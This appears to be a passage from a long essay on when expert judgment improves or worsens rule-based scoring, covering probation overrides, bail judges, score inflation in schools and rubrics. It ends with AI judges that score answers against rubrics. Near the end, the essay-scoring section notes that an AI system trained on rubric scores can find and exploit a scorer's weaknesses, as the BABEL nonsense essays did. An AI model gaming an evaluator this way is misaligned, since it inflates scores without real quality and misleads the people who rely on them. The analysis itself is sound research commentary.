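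The AUCs also compare overridden people only with each other. Officers could have ranked them badly and still been right that the group as a whole was more dangerous than its scores implied. We can check this because Cohen and colleagues also matched overridden people with similar people who had the same original level and kept it. Police rearrested 7% of the overridden people with low scores, 19% of those with low/moderate scores and 28% of those with moderate scores. The matched results imply rates of about 6%, 18% and 29% for the people whose levels stayed the same. The people whom officers moved up were about as risky as their original scores indicated.

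Cohen and colleagues emphasize another result from the matched groups, in which overridden people had less than half the odds of rearrest. That comparison adjusts for the risk level after the override, so it compares people whom officers moved up to high risk with people who had already scored high. A lower rearrest rate among those moved up shows that officers moved them too far, but it doesn't show that they were safer than others with the same score.

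The officers' written reasons suggest that one source of error was double counting. Drug and alcohol problems were the most common reason, cited in 25% of discretionary overrides, and more than half of all the reasons concerned things that the PCRA already measures. The officer in the example, for instance, would be counting the man's drug use twice. That could be justified if the tool gave drug use too little weight, but the rearrest rates don't suggest that officers were correcting such a fault. Some reasons had nothing to do with prediction. About 9% of discretionary overrides cited electronic or other location monitoring, which makes more work for an officer whether or not the person is dangerous.

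### Could closer supervision explain the result?

An officer who raises someone's level also changes how that person is supervised. If closer supervision prevents crimes, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. (It could also have the opposite effect, because an officer who watches someone more closely may discover more offences.)

Cohen and colleagues answer that the overall rearrest rate for overridden people was 15.0% under both the original and the new levels, so the overrides only reshuffled the same people into different categories. This doesn't meet the objection, because both rates count the same people and the same arrests, so they would match whether or not supervision made a difference. Suppose officers move 100 people from low to high risk, and closer supervision prevents eight of the 15 rearrests that would otherwise have happened. The rate is 7% whether we list those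 people under their old level or their new one. To find out whether supervision made a difference, we need to know what would have happened to these people without it.

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) try to estimate how overriding a risk score affects rearrest among people released on parole in Georgia. A score from 1 to 10 recommends standard, high or specialized supervision, and officers can depart from the recommendation. The researchers compared 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels. Within three years, police rearrested 55% of those whom officers had moved to a higher level and 62% of those whose officers followed the score. When the researchers adjusted for the parolees' backgrounds in various ways, the difference was 5 to 8 percentage points. Moving parolees to a lower level made no clear difference to rearrest.

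If closer supervision had as much effect in the federal system as estimated in Georgia, the overridden people there would have been riskier than their scores implied, and the officers would have been partly right. But the Georgia estimate isn't secure, because the officers didn't choose at random whom to move up. The parolees they chose were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs, though more convictions for violence. People with fewer past arrests tend to have fewer later ones. Assamidanov and Powell adjust for these recorded differences and argue that any remaining bias probably runs the other way, since officers would pick people they considered dangerous. But that argument assumes the officers could tell who was dangerous, which is the question in dispute.

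Even if supervision does prevent crime, the federal policy on sex offences is still flawed. It assigns almost everyone it covers to the highest supervision level, which gives officers no way to decide who among them needs the most attention.

### Overrides elsewhere

The federal study counted arrests for any offence, but an officer who raises a sex offender's risk level is probably worried about another sex offence. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, measured both. Their tool, the LS/CMI, predicted sex offenders' new sexual offences with an AUC of .74 and their general reoffending with an AUC of .77. Overrides made it less accurate, especially for sex offenders, whose risk levels the assessors raised too much. The assessors also considered characteristics unrelated to risk.

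The table adds other studies of overrides. Most of the figures come from the review of earlier work by Cohen and colleagues.

| People assessed | Overridden | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,539 people in Ontario | 15.4% | 94% upward | Generally worse |
| 11,008 young offenders in Ohio | 7% | – | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| 3,646 adults in Canada | 6.5% | 39% upward | Worse among those overridden |
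| 204 young sex offenders in Canada | 74% | All upward | Worse |
| 184 other young offenders in Canada | 42% | All upward | Worse |

Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018) studied 3,646 adults. Unusually, most of the overrides lowered the risk level (144, versus 93 that raised it). The study found that upward and downward overrides had different results, so averaging them can mislead. But with so few overrides, its estimates for each direction must be rough.

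Officers usually override upward, probably because they fear being blamed if they lower someone's level and that person commits a serious crime. Nobody notices when they supervise a harmless person too closely. According to Cohen and colleagues, many federal officers believed it was better to err on the side of caution with sex offenders. This may be a reasonable way to weigh the two mistakes, but a higher level then no longer means that the officer expects more crime.

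Minnesota's committees changed the recommended level in roughly half of the cases, far more often than rare facts that invalidate a score could plausibly occur. Each committee includes a prison or treatment facility head, a police representative, a treatment professional, a caseworker and someone from victim services. Duwe and Rocque (2018), whose study Palo Alto University summarizes, found that the committees' changes significantly worsened predictions of new sex offences. Police rearrested only 26 of the study's 650 offenders for a sex offence within four years, so it is uncertain how much accuracy the changes lost.

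### Bail judges and missing outcomes

Bail decisions pose a different problem, because researchers can see misconduct only among defendants whom a judge released. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate what they couldn't observe. (The detailed figures here come from their 2023 working paper, which has the same main results.)

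The study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The law allowed judges to consider only this risk. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, so unlike probation officers, they made many lenient exceptions.

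A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more cautious, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many defendants would have committed misconduct if the algorithm had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. This required knowing the average risk of everyone below a given score, including those whom judges had detained.

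Judges in this court got their cases more or less by chance, depending on who was on duty, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain score, and 16% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90%, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if all defendants below that score were released. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line like this to the data from all 62 judges for each of a range of scores.

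An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The estimated misconduct rate for all defendants was 14.7%, and the observed rate among those released was 15.9%. With an overall release rate of 83%, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. That figure has a very wide margin of error, but it suggests that the judges were often detaining the wrong people.

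The method assumes the line stays straight up to a release rate that few judges reach. Without that assumption, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes whatever is most favourable to the judges about everyone else. The estimated share doing worse is still at least 87%. The share who did better is less certain. With a standard error of about 6 percentage points, it could be almost none or as much as a fifth.

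### What the better judges did differently

Some judges seem to be consistently better than others. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at .64 after allowing for chance. Experience, political affiliation, having a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict which judges did better. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

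The researchers compared two groups of judges. The "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of these judges may well be no better than the algorithm. The comparison is therefore between clearly poor judges and all the rest.

Both groups treated the facts in the algorithm's score in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues used those facts to model each group's decisions. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model while the worse judges fell short of theirs. In the lens equation's terms, the better judges had enough valid knowledge outside the formula to outweigh their inconsistency.

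Judges usually decided before the hearing, so this knowledge didn't come from meeting defendants. They used a written report that included details the algorithm didn't use. The worse judges gave too much weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They gave too little weight to court staff's warnings that a defendant might be a threat to others, which predicted more. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones said they paid more attention to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to demographic facts such as race.

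The worse judges also let unrelated cases affect their decisions. After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw in their next four shifts. The better group's release rate did not change noticeably. Across all the judges, the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among those released.

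The better judges also more often ordered treatment for drug and alcohol problems, supervision, or no contact with a victim, while the worse judges more often set cash bail. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage may come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. A city would benefit either way, but an algorithm that copied only their release decisions would not get the full benefit.

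Employers also have missing outcomes, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires, as Angelova and colleagues report. Frequent overrides were not a similar warning sign among the bail judges. The medical evidence is also mixed. Most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

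### Why people resist rules

Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021), in *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, list several reasons why people prefer their own judgment to a rule. It gives them more autonomy and professional status, and they feel more confident in it. Many also believe they can tell when a rule is wrong and learn from their mistakes. Seeing a rule make errors also puts people off it, which Dietvorst and colleagues named algorithm aversion in 2015. Even useful rules for predicting human behaviour make many errors, so people who get regular feedback have many chances to lose faith in them.

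Neumann and colleagues tested whether explaining the evidence helps. They asked 171 people, mostly students, to predict the first-year grades of real psychology applicants. Participants saw each applicant's school grades, admission test score and personal statement, which added nothing of value. They also saw the prediction of a rule that used only the grades and the test. Some participants first watched a ten-minute video about why rules predict better. They departed from the rule by an average of 0.39 grade points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.52 for the others, and their predictions were more accurate. A month later they still followed the rule more closely but were no longer detectably more accurate.

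Even participants who had watched the video and could earn a little money for accuracy predicted less accurately than the rule. Depending on the group, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was .10 to .19 lower for participants than for the rule. The stakes were low and most of the judges were inexperienced, but probation officers with strong views about their cases may well be harder to persuade than students.

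Recommendations do influence the people who receive them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a related case, in which a recommendation becomes a default that people are reluctant to reject, as when a judge hesitates to release someone the algorithm has called high-risk. Such a judge may follow the rule even when there is a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the rule doesn't take into account.

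### Designs for discretion

Agencies that use risk scores, and developers who let experts correct an AI judge's scores, can leave room for judgment in several ways. The simplest is to let experts override any score if they give a written reason. The federal system also required a supervisor's approval, and its overrides still made predictions worse. Developers of risk tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10% of cases, or perhaps 2 to 3%. Federal officers overrode close to 10%, so a limit of that size doesn't guarantee good overrides.

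Duwe and Rocque suggest limiting which cases staff may override and how far they may depart from the score. The federal results fit this advice. Discretionary overrides mostly moved people up by one level and did much less damage than sex-offence overrides, which often moved them up by two or three. The two kinds of override also differed in other ways, so the size of the move may not fully explain the result. Allowing small adjustments may also help people accept a rule. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly.

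A stricter design allows overrides only for listed facts that predict the outcome beyond what the score already captures. The federal policy on sex offences used a list, but without evidence that the listed facts improved prediction. Officers doubted that a general tool could work for sex offenders, but later research found that it did and that many sex offenders had lower rearrest rates than other people under supervision. The federal courts then changed the policy to require officers to complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a level. The bail study suggests a better source for such a list, namely the facts that the more successful judges use. Researchers could test these facts and add the useful ones to the algorithm.

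The rule can also include the expert's opinion as one more cue, which Sawyer called mechanical synthesis. Suppose the federal officer could add or subtract up to 2 points from the PCRA total. The man with 5 points could then rise from low to low/moderate but no further, however worried she was. The agency could later check whether officers' adjustments predict anything and change their weight accordingly. But a small weight can't deal with a broken leg. If a man with 14 points becomes paralysed, taking 2 points off would still leave him at moderate risk. A sensible rule would give the officer's general impression a small weight and let a short list of decisive facts override the score completely.

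Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy suits every judge, because discretion improves skilled judges' decisions but makes other judges' decisions worse. Their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the skilled ones, which makes it hard to give discretion only to them. Another approach is to design the algorithm around how people use it. In one test, the best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure, and it led to better decisions than people or any algorithm made alone.

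Cohen and colleagues don't recommend abolishing overrides. Officers who can't change a risk level may change the answers that produce it, or supervise a low-risk person closely anyway. The records would then no longer show where the officer and the tool disagreed. An agency that keeps overrides could learn much more from them by granting a random half of the requests in borderline cases. Comparing the two halves would show whether closer supervision had prevented any crimes, and the refused half would show how risky these people were without it.

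## How explicit criteria change what people do

Probation officers who can't override a risk score may change the answers that produce it. Students, job applicants and schools also have reason to adapt when a score decides what happens to them, and a rule that worked well before they adapted may then fail. Most comparisons of rules with experts couldn't have detected this, because the people being judged either didn't know the rule or couldn't act on it. Burgess's parolees couldn't shorten their criminal records, and Sarbin's freshmen had earned their school ranks before he used those ranks in his equation.

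Washback is the effect of an assessment on what people teach, learn and produce. It can be good, as when an oral exam leads a language teacher to spend more time on conversation. Campbell's law describes the harmful kind. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1975 that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Koretz gives airlines' punctuality figures as one example in *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability*. In 1951, the test designer E. F. Lindquist had similarly predicted that the wide use of a test in schools would weaken its correlation with the abilities it stood for, because teachers would start to aim at whatever the test measured. Koretz (2015) quotes him at length in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*.

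### Two skills and one score

When the exam board in the earthquake example dropped its marks for argument, its examiners agreed more but measured the skill less well. That calculation assumed that students would go on studying as before. Suppose instead that a student has ten hours a week, and that h hours spent on either knowledge or argument give her 20 × √h points of skill in it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. If both count equally, her best plan is to spend five hours on each:

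knowledge 20 × √5 = 45, argument 20 × √5 = 45, total 89 (before rounding)

If only knowledge counts, she might spend nine hours on it and one on argument:

knowledge 20 × √9 = 60, argument 20 × √1 = 20, total 80

The student's score rises from 45 to 60 while her total skill falls. If all her classmates make the same change, they keep their places in the ranking, and the scores correlate with total skill as well as before. A correlation can't reveal a change that affects everyone equally, and most of the evidence for rules consists of correlations.

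If only some students make the change, the correlation also falls, because those who neglect argument most get the highest scores. Leaving out a cue does the most harm when the cues are negatively correlated. Rewarding some qualities while ignoring others pushes them towards a negative correlation, because students take time from the ignored qualities to work on the rewarded ones.

The loss isn't inevitable. The student's total would return to about 89 if the new exam made her work 13 hours a week, with 12 of them on knowledge. A shift towards knowledge would also have helped her if she had been neglecting it. In American schools, the shift seems to have been harmful at least once. According to *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, when tests covered only simple skills, teachers spent no time on more demanding ones.

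### Score inflation in schools

Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in learning. To detect it, researchers need a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared students for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, used this method in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to a similar one in 1986. Teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, although they faced no formal penalties. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

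The test scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is typical of American third graders in spring and each tenth of a point represents a month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. Its score fell to 3.7 with the switch to the new test and rose to 4.3 by 1990, an apparent gain of six months. On the old test in 1990, however, it scored only 3.83, or 3.7 when compared with a more recent national sample. The median school therefore scored about 3.7 on each test when teachers weren't used to preparing for it. The two scales aren't fully comparable, but the simplest explanation is that third graders' mathematics skills had hardly changed.

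Students may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel version of the new test a few weeks after the official one, and the median student scored at the 78th percentile in mathematics both times. A third group took a test the researchers had written to cover the same content, partly with open-ended questions. After an adjustment for its difficulty, based on results from two other districts, these students scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading than on the official test.

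Reading scores on the old and new tests were much closer, and the median student's grade equivalent was the same on both. This fits the explanation, because the district's reading scores had risen by only a month since the new test's first year, so there was little inflation to find.

Inflation also varied from school to school. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored lower on the old test by a year or more, while five others scored slightly higher on it. *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability*, from the American teachers' union AFT, concludes that officials who act on such scores will sometimes reward or punish the wrong schools.

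The researchers randomly assigned which schools took which test but couldn't randomly assign pressure. The study is therefore strong evidence that the gains didn't carry over to other tests and weaker evidence that pressure was the reason. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a polemic against this line of research, calls the evidence thin, notes that the district and its tests remain anonymous, and blames lax test security. Poor security doesn't explain this result well. If students had seen the questions in advance or had help from teachers, they should have done worse on the parallel version, though practice could have hidden a small drop.

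Later studies name the states and tests involved. Most compare a state's own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples students nationwide and has no consequences for them or their schools. The Texas figures come from *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000). The average for 26 states comes from an earlier study by Ho, cited in Reardon, Ho and Min (2026). The table gives gains in standard deviations.

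| Students | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading | 1992–94 | .76 | −.03 | .79 |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading | 1994–98 | .31 to .49 | .13 to .15 | about .2 to .3 |
| 26 states, average | 2003–05 | – | – | .08 |

Kentucky's result is the most relevant to rubrics. Its test consisted mainly of written answers and practical tasks, so multiple-choice tricks can't explain the gap. State law also required the test to follow NAEP's framework, so differences in content probably don't explain it either. In a 2008 Education Week interview, Koretz used Kentucky to argue that even a test that covers the right material will produce inflated scores if teachers neglect other important material.

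But Kentucky was an extreme case. The average gap across the 26 states was about a tenth as large over the same length of time, and some of it may reflect differences in what the tests covered. In Texas, fourth graders also improved on NAEP in mathematics, by .25 to .43, well above the national trend. They had probably learned more mathematics, though the state test overstated how much. Koretz himself says nobody knows the net effect of high-stakes testing on learning, because the research designs and data are too weak.

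Koretz also cites Kentucky data in which scores on the two kinds of test remained as correlated as before despite severe inflation, as in the example of the student with ten hours. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a standard handbook for test designers, endorses the conclusion that validity evidence gathered when little depends on a test is inadequate once officials use the test to hold schools to account.

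### Reallocation and coaching

Koretz describes two ways in which honest teachers can inflate scores. In reallocation, they move time from material that the test omits to material that it covers. Their students do know the tested material, but it is a mistake to assume that they know the rest equally well. In coaching, teachers teach incidental features of the test, including details of its scoring rubrics, and their students may not know even the tested material.

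New York's eighth-grade mathematics test offered opportunities for both. In four years it tested one algebra standard six times and another not at all. Over five years it had 12 questions on percentages, and 11 of them gave a base amount and a percentage and asked for the product or a new total. In seventh grade, most questions on scientific notation asked which of four numbers was largest, so students could get them right by looking for the biggest exponent, without knowing what an exponent is. A commercial guide to the Massachusetts exam told students to remember that right-angled triangles often have sides in the ratio 3:4:5, which lets them answer many questions on Pythagoras's theorem without understanding it.

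Such regularities help test designers because similar questions make it easier to compare one year with the next and cost less to write. But Koretz argues that when there is pressure to raise scores, the result is a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### What rubrics do to students' work

Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, makes the same complaint about writing. She accepts that standardized scoring makes markers more reliable, but argues that good writing needs individual expression, so standardized writing isn't good writing. *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024) gives an example of how a rubric could standardize writing. One well-used writing rubric, since revised 12 times, originally had teachers judge sentence fluency by counting complex and compound sentences. A good writer may well use more of them, but a student who knows the criterion can meet it by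 joining short sentences with "because".

Harry Torrance reported in 2007 on colleges and workplace training in England, where students had detailed criteria, coaching on how to meet them, and chances to resubmit. More of them succeeded, but he thought compliance with criteria was coming to replace learning. His evidence came mainly from interviews and case studies, which can show how students and tutors understood their work but not what the students would have learned without the criteria.

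Royce Sadler argued on philosophical grounds in 2009 that no list of criteria can cover everything that makes work good, because a marker often recognizes a strength or a fault only on seeing it in a particular piece of work. An essay can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be dull, and adding a criterion for dullness won't cover a different fault in the next essay. Pinot de Moira's finding about English exams supports part of this argument, since she traced most disagreement between markers to peculiarities of individual answers. Sadler doesn't show how much a rubric misses. The loss may be small if essays with the listed qualities usually have the unlisted ones too, at least until students start writing to meet the criteria.

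Rubrics do better in experiments. Andrade, Du and Wang (2008) had primary-school pupils read a model text, list the qualities of good writing and assess their own drafts with a rubric. Their finished work scored higher than that of pupils who listed the qualities but revised without a rubric. In 2023, Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues pooled 21 studies and found that rubrics raised academic performance by an average of .45 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen student with a rubric would outscore one without about 62% of the time.

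In 2020, Panadero and Jonsson also reviewed criticisms of rubrics in 27 publications. They found that many rested on opinion or anecdote, and that others applied to poor uses of rubrics rather than to rubrics in general. Their point about evidence is fair, because Mabry and Sadler offer arguments and examples and Torrance offers interviews, while much of the evidence that rubrics help comes from comparisons between groups.

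But those comparisons may not answer the critics. In Andrade's study, the researchers scored the pupils' work on the same criteria the pupils had used to revise it. Both sides would predict higher scores on the listed criteria, and those scores don't measure unlisted qualities. Kentucky's state test would also have looked like a success if nobody had compared it with NAEP. In a better experiment, judges who had never seen the rubric would choose the better essay from pairs written with and without it. Classroom experiments are also usually short and low-stakes. A rubric could help students improve an essay this month and still narrow what they write after years of exams that reward the same criteria.

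### Coaching for structured interviews

Structured interviews are easier to prepare for than unstructured ones, because every candidate gets the same questions and a good answer has to match a written scale. In 1998, Maurer, Solamon and Troxtel studied police officers and firefighters competing for promotion, who could attend a session on how the interview worked and how to prepare. Those who attended did better. Attendance was voluntary, so some of the difference may reflect motivation that the researchers' adjustments didn't capture.

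Coaching can raise interview scores without making them worse at predicting job performance. Maurer and colleagues reported in 2008 that a structured interview was, if anything, more valid among coached candidates. A likely reason is that coaching removed differences in how well candidates understood the format, which have little to do with police work. Teaching candidates to consider each side of a problem before answering could even improve how they do the job. Giving them stories to recite would be more likely to raise their scores without improving their work.

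Working out what an interviewer wants can be a useful skill. Ingold and colleagues found in 2015 that candidates who were better at guessing a situational interview's criteria also performed better at work, and that this partly explained why the interview predicted performance. Announcing the criteria would be fairer to candidates who guess poorly, but could remove some of the information that helps the interview predict performance. A firm can't tell which effect is larger without rechecking the interview's validity once candidates know how it works.

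### Essays written for a machine

Automated essay scoring shows how a score can become a poor measure of quality when people try to raise it. Older systems, such as ETS's e-rater, measure features including length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, and combine them with weights fitted to human markers' scores. On ordinary essays, these systems agree with a human marker about as well as two human markers agree with each other. They work because students who write long essays with unusual words usually write better ones. But a student can add length and unusual words to raise the score without making the essay better.

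In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One commercial automated scoring system gave its essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6, and e-rater, another automated scorer, also gave BABEL essays high marks.

ETS had itself invited attacks of this kind. In a study published in 2001, Powers and colleagues asked writing experts to produce essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than human readers would. The experts found it easier to get scores that were too high. One repeated the same text many times.

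These results show that the systems could be fooled, but they aren't evidence that many students fooled them. Students can't run BABEL in an exam hall, and on the GRE, the graduate admissions test for which ETS uses e-rater, a person also reads every essay. Even so, the systems' agreement with human markers didn't reveal the weakness, because it was measured on essays whose writers weren't trying to exploit the systems. ETS researchers later trained a detector on BABEL essays, but it may not recognize nonsense from other programs. An AI system trained on rubric scores can find such weaknesses without anyone planning an attack.

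### Remedies

The obvious response is to vary the tasks. A student who expects 3:4:5 triangles will struggle with one whose third side isn't a whole number. Koretz cites a study in which students did better on close copies of earlier questions than on questions with the same content in a less familiar form, and another in which gains were larger on material that had carried more weight in previous years. Both studies suggest that variation would reduce inflation, but neither tested a varied exam over several years. Variation is expensive and makes scores less stable, and parents and teachers protest when an important exam surprises them.

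An exam board can also keep some criteria secret. This makes it harder for students to tailor their work to the criteria, but they can't learn from a criterion they have never seen, and those with experienced tutors may guess it anyway. A reasonable compromise is to publish the broad qualities of good work and withhold the particular tasks and detailed scoring points. Teachers gradually work out what is hidden as they see more marked papers, so the board has to keep changing it.

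Audit tests detect score inflation but don't prevent it. A separate test such as NAEP isn't always available for the right subject and age group, so Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried placing audit questions inside New York's mathematics tests in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016). The audit questions covered relevant material but avoided the tests' usual patterns. If an exam always uses triangles with simple whole-number sides, for example, an audit question might give students a calculator and a triangle whose sides aren't all whole numbers.

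Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that teachers coached students for the test. The researchers therefore checked whether the score gap between ordinary and audit questions was larger for the students teachers had most reason to coach, such as students who had just missed the proficiency mark the year before. The gap was larger for these students in many of the trials, but there was no such difference in a number of others. The trials were weak tests, and in one of the three studies each student answered only four audit questions.

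The economist Derek Neal has proposed using separate tests for the two purposes, an unpredictable one for judging teachers and a stable one for following students' progress. This would roughly double the testing time. It would also fail if people began to judge teachers by the stable test too, since teachers can feel pressure even without formal penalties. Any audit whose results become public could fail in the same way.

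In a holistic check, an expert looks for what the criteria missed. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, recommends restoring a role for professional judgment alongside several measures of achievement, but offers this as something to try. The most direct evidence comes from essay scoring, where human readers easily spotted the repeated text that had inflated e-rater's scores. Subtler exploitation is harder to catch because experts have weaknesses too, such as the preference for long essays that probably influenced the TOEFL markers.

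The check doesn't have to cover every case. If 3% of 10,000 essays are nonsense with high scores, an expert who reads 100 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − .97¹⁰⁰). If only one essay in 1,000 is nonsense, the chance falls to about 10%, and the expert would need to read roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance. Reading only the highest-scoring essays would take less time, since essays that successfully exploit the criteria will be among them.

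## AI judges that score with rubrics

An AI judge can read every essay, whereas an expert may only have time for a sample. The AI judge gives a verdict on each criterion in the rubric, and a short program combines the verdicts into a score.

Let g be 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the criterion's weight. The score is the weighted sum over all the criteria:

score = Σ w·g = w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + …

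Suppose someone asks what to do because their father has had chest pain for 20 minutes, and a doctor has written four criteria for a good answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Says to check for an allergy before giving aspirin | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses words a frightened relative can follow | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a dangerous dose | −3 | 0 | 0 |
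| Score out of 10 | | 7 | 5 |

Answer A gets 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 7. Answer B says to "have a doctor see him urgently", and the judge decided this wasn't the same as calling an ambulance. If the judge had decided otherwise, B would have scored 10 and won. The addition is mechanical, but each verdict requires judgment, as when an examiner decides whether a student's wording matches a point in the mark scheme.

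### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, works this way on a large scale. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Physicians wrote the criteria and set their weights, and the AI judge doesn't see the weights. HealthBench is therefore a rule written by experts, and nobody has fitted it to patient outcomes.

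OpenAI also had physicians give their own verdicts on 34 of the more general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, typically with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and agreed in 77.5%. They counted criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree in about 65% of cases. Kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, is a little under .4. By the square-root rule for reliability, even a perfect judge's verdicts could correlate only about .6 with those of a single physician.

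GPT-4.1, the AI judge in HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *PRBench* (2025) reports a similar result for expert-written rubrics on professional tasks. The better AI judges had a kappa of about .60 with experts, compared with .59 between experts. These results show that an AI judge can stand in for another expert's opinion, but they don't show whether the experts' opinions are right, because there is no later outcome to compare them with.

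Agreement between AI judges also depends on the answers they are judging. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges gave verdicts on 931 criteria for research reports by three AI systems. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was .65 for the weakest system and .40 for the strongest, so verdicts may become less dependable as the models under test improve.

### Overall scores and separate verdicts

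Fixed rules helped in assessing people partly because experts weighed the same factors differently from case to case. If AI judges do the same, adding up their separate verdicts should predict human scores better than their overall scores do, especially when the judges are inconsistent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, reports that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. But the judges in that comparison can differ as well as the scoring methods. A cleaner test has the same model score the same work in different ways.

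*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with student essays and with summaries, both of which already had overall scores from people. The table shows how closely each model's scores agreed with the human ones, using a version of kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones.

| Work | AI judge | One overall score | Separate traits, combined | Checklist, combined |
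|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-4o mini | .46 | .56 | .46 |
| Essays | GPT-4o | .44 | .49 | .45 |
| Essays | Llama 3.1 8B | .20 | .42 | .32 |
| Essays | Llama 3.1 70B | .48 | .49 | .38 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o mini | .33 | .09 | .27 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o | .17 | .09 | .33 |

On essays, combining trait scores worked better than using an overall score for all four judges. The gain was largest for the smallest model, Llama 8B, and almost zero for the larger Llama model. This fits the prediction if the small model was also the least consistent, but its low score could equally reflect bad weights or excessive severity. On summaries, combining trait scores did worse than an overall score with both GPT judges, perhaps because the traits didn't match what people had valued in a summary, a problem that adding up verdicts consistently can't correct.

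Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, also compared two ways of using a rubric. The judge either reads the whole rubric and returns all its verdicts at once, or answers a separate request for each criterion. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two sets of scores put a pair of essays in the same order. The table gives the results for one argumentative essay question. Where the judge scored traits, the result is an average over five traits.

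| AI judge | One overall score | All traits at once | One trait at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .44 | .44 | .45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .58 | .52 | .54 |

The last two columns are directly comparable and differ by only .01 to .02. The overall figures aren't strictly comparable with the trait figures, because the human scores behind them came from different rubrics. Adding three sample essays and more context to the separate requests raised GPT-4o's average to about .54 but didn't help Llama. Sample texts had also helped human raters more than checklists did.

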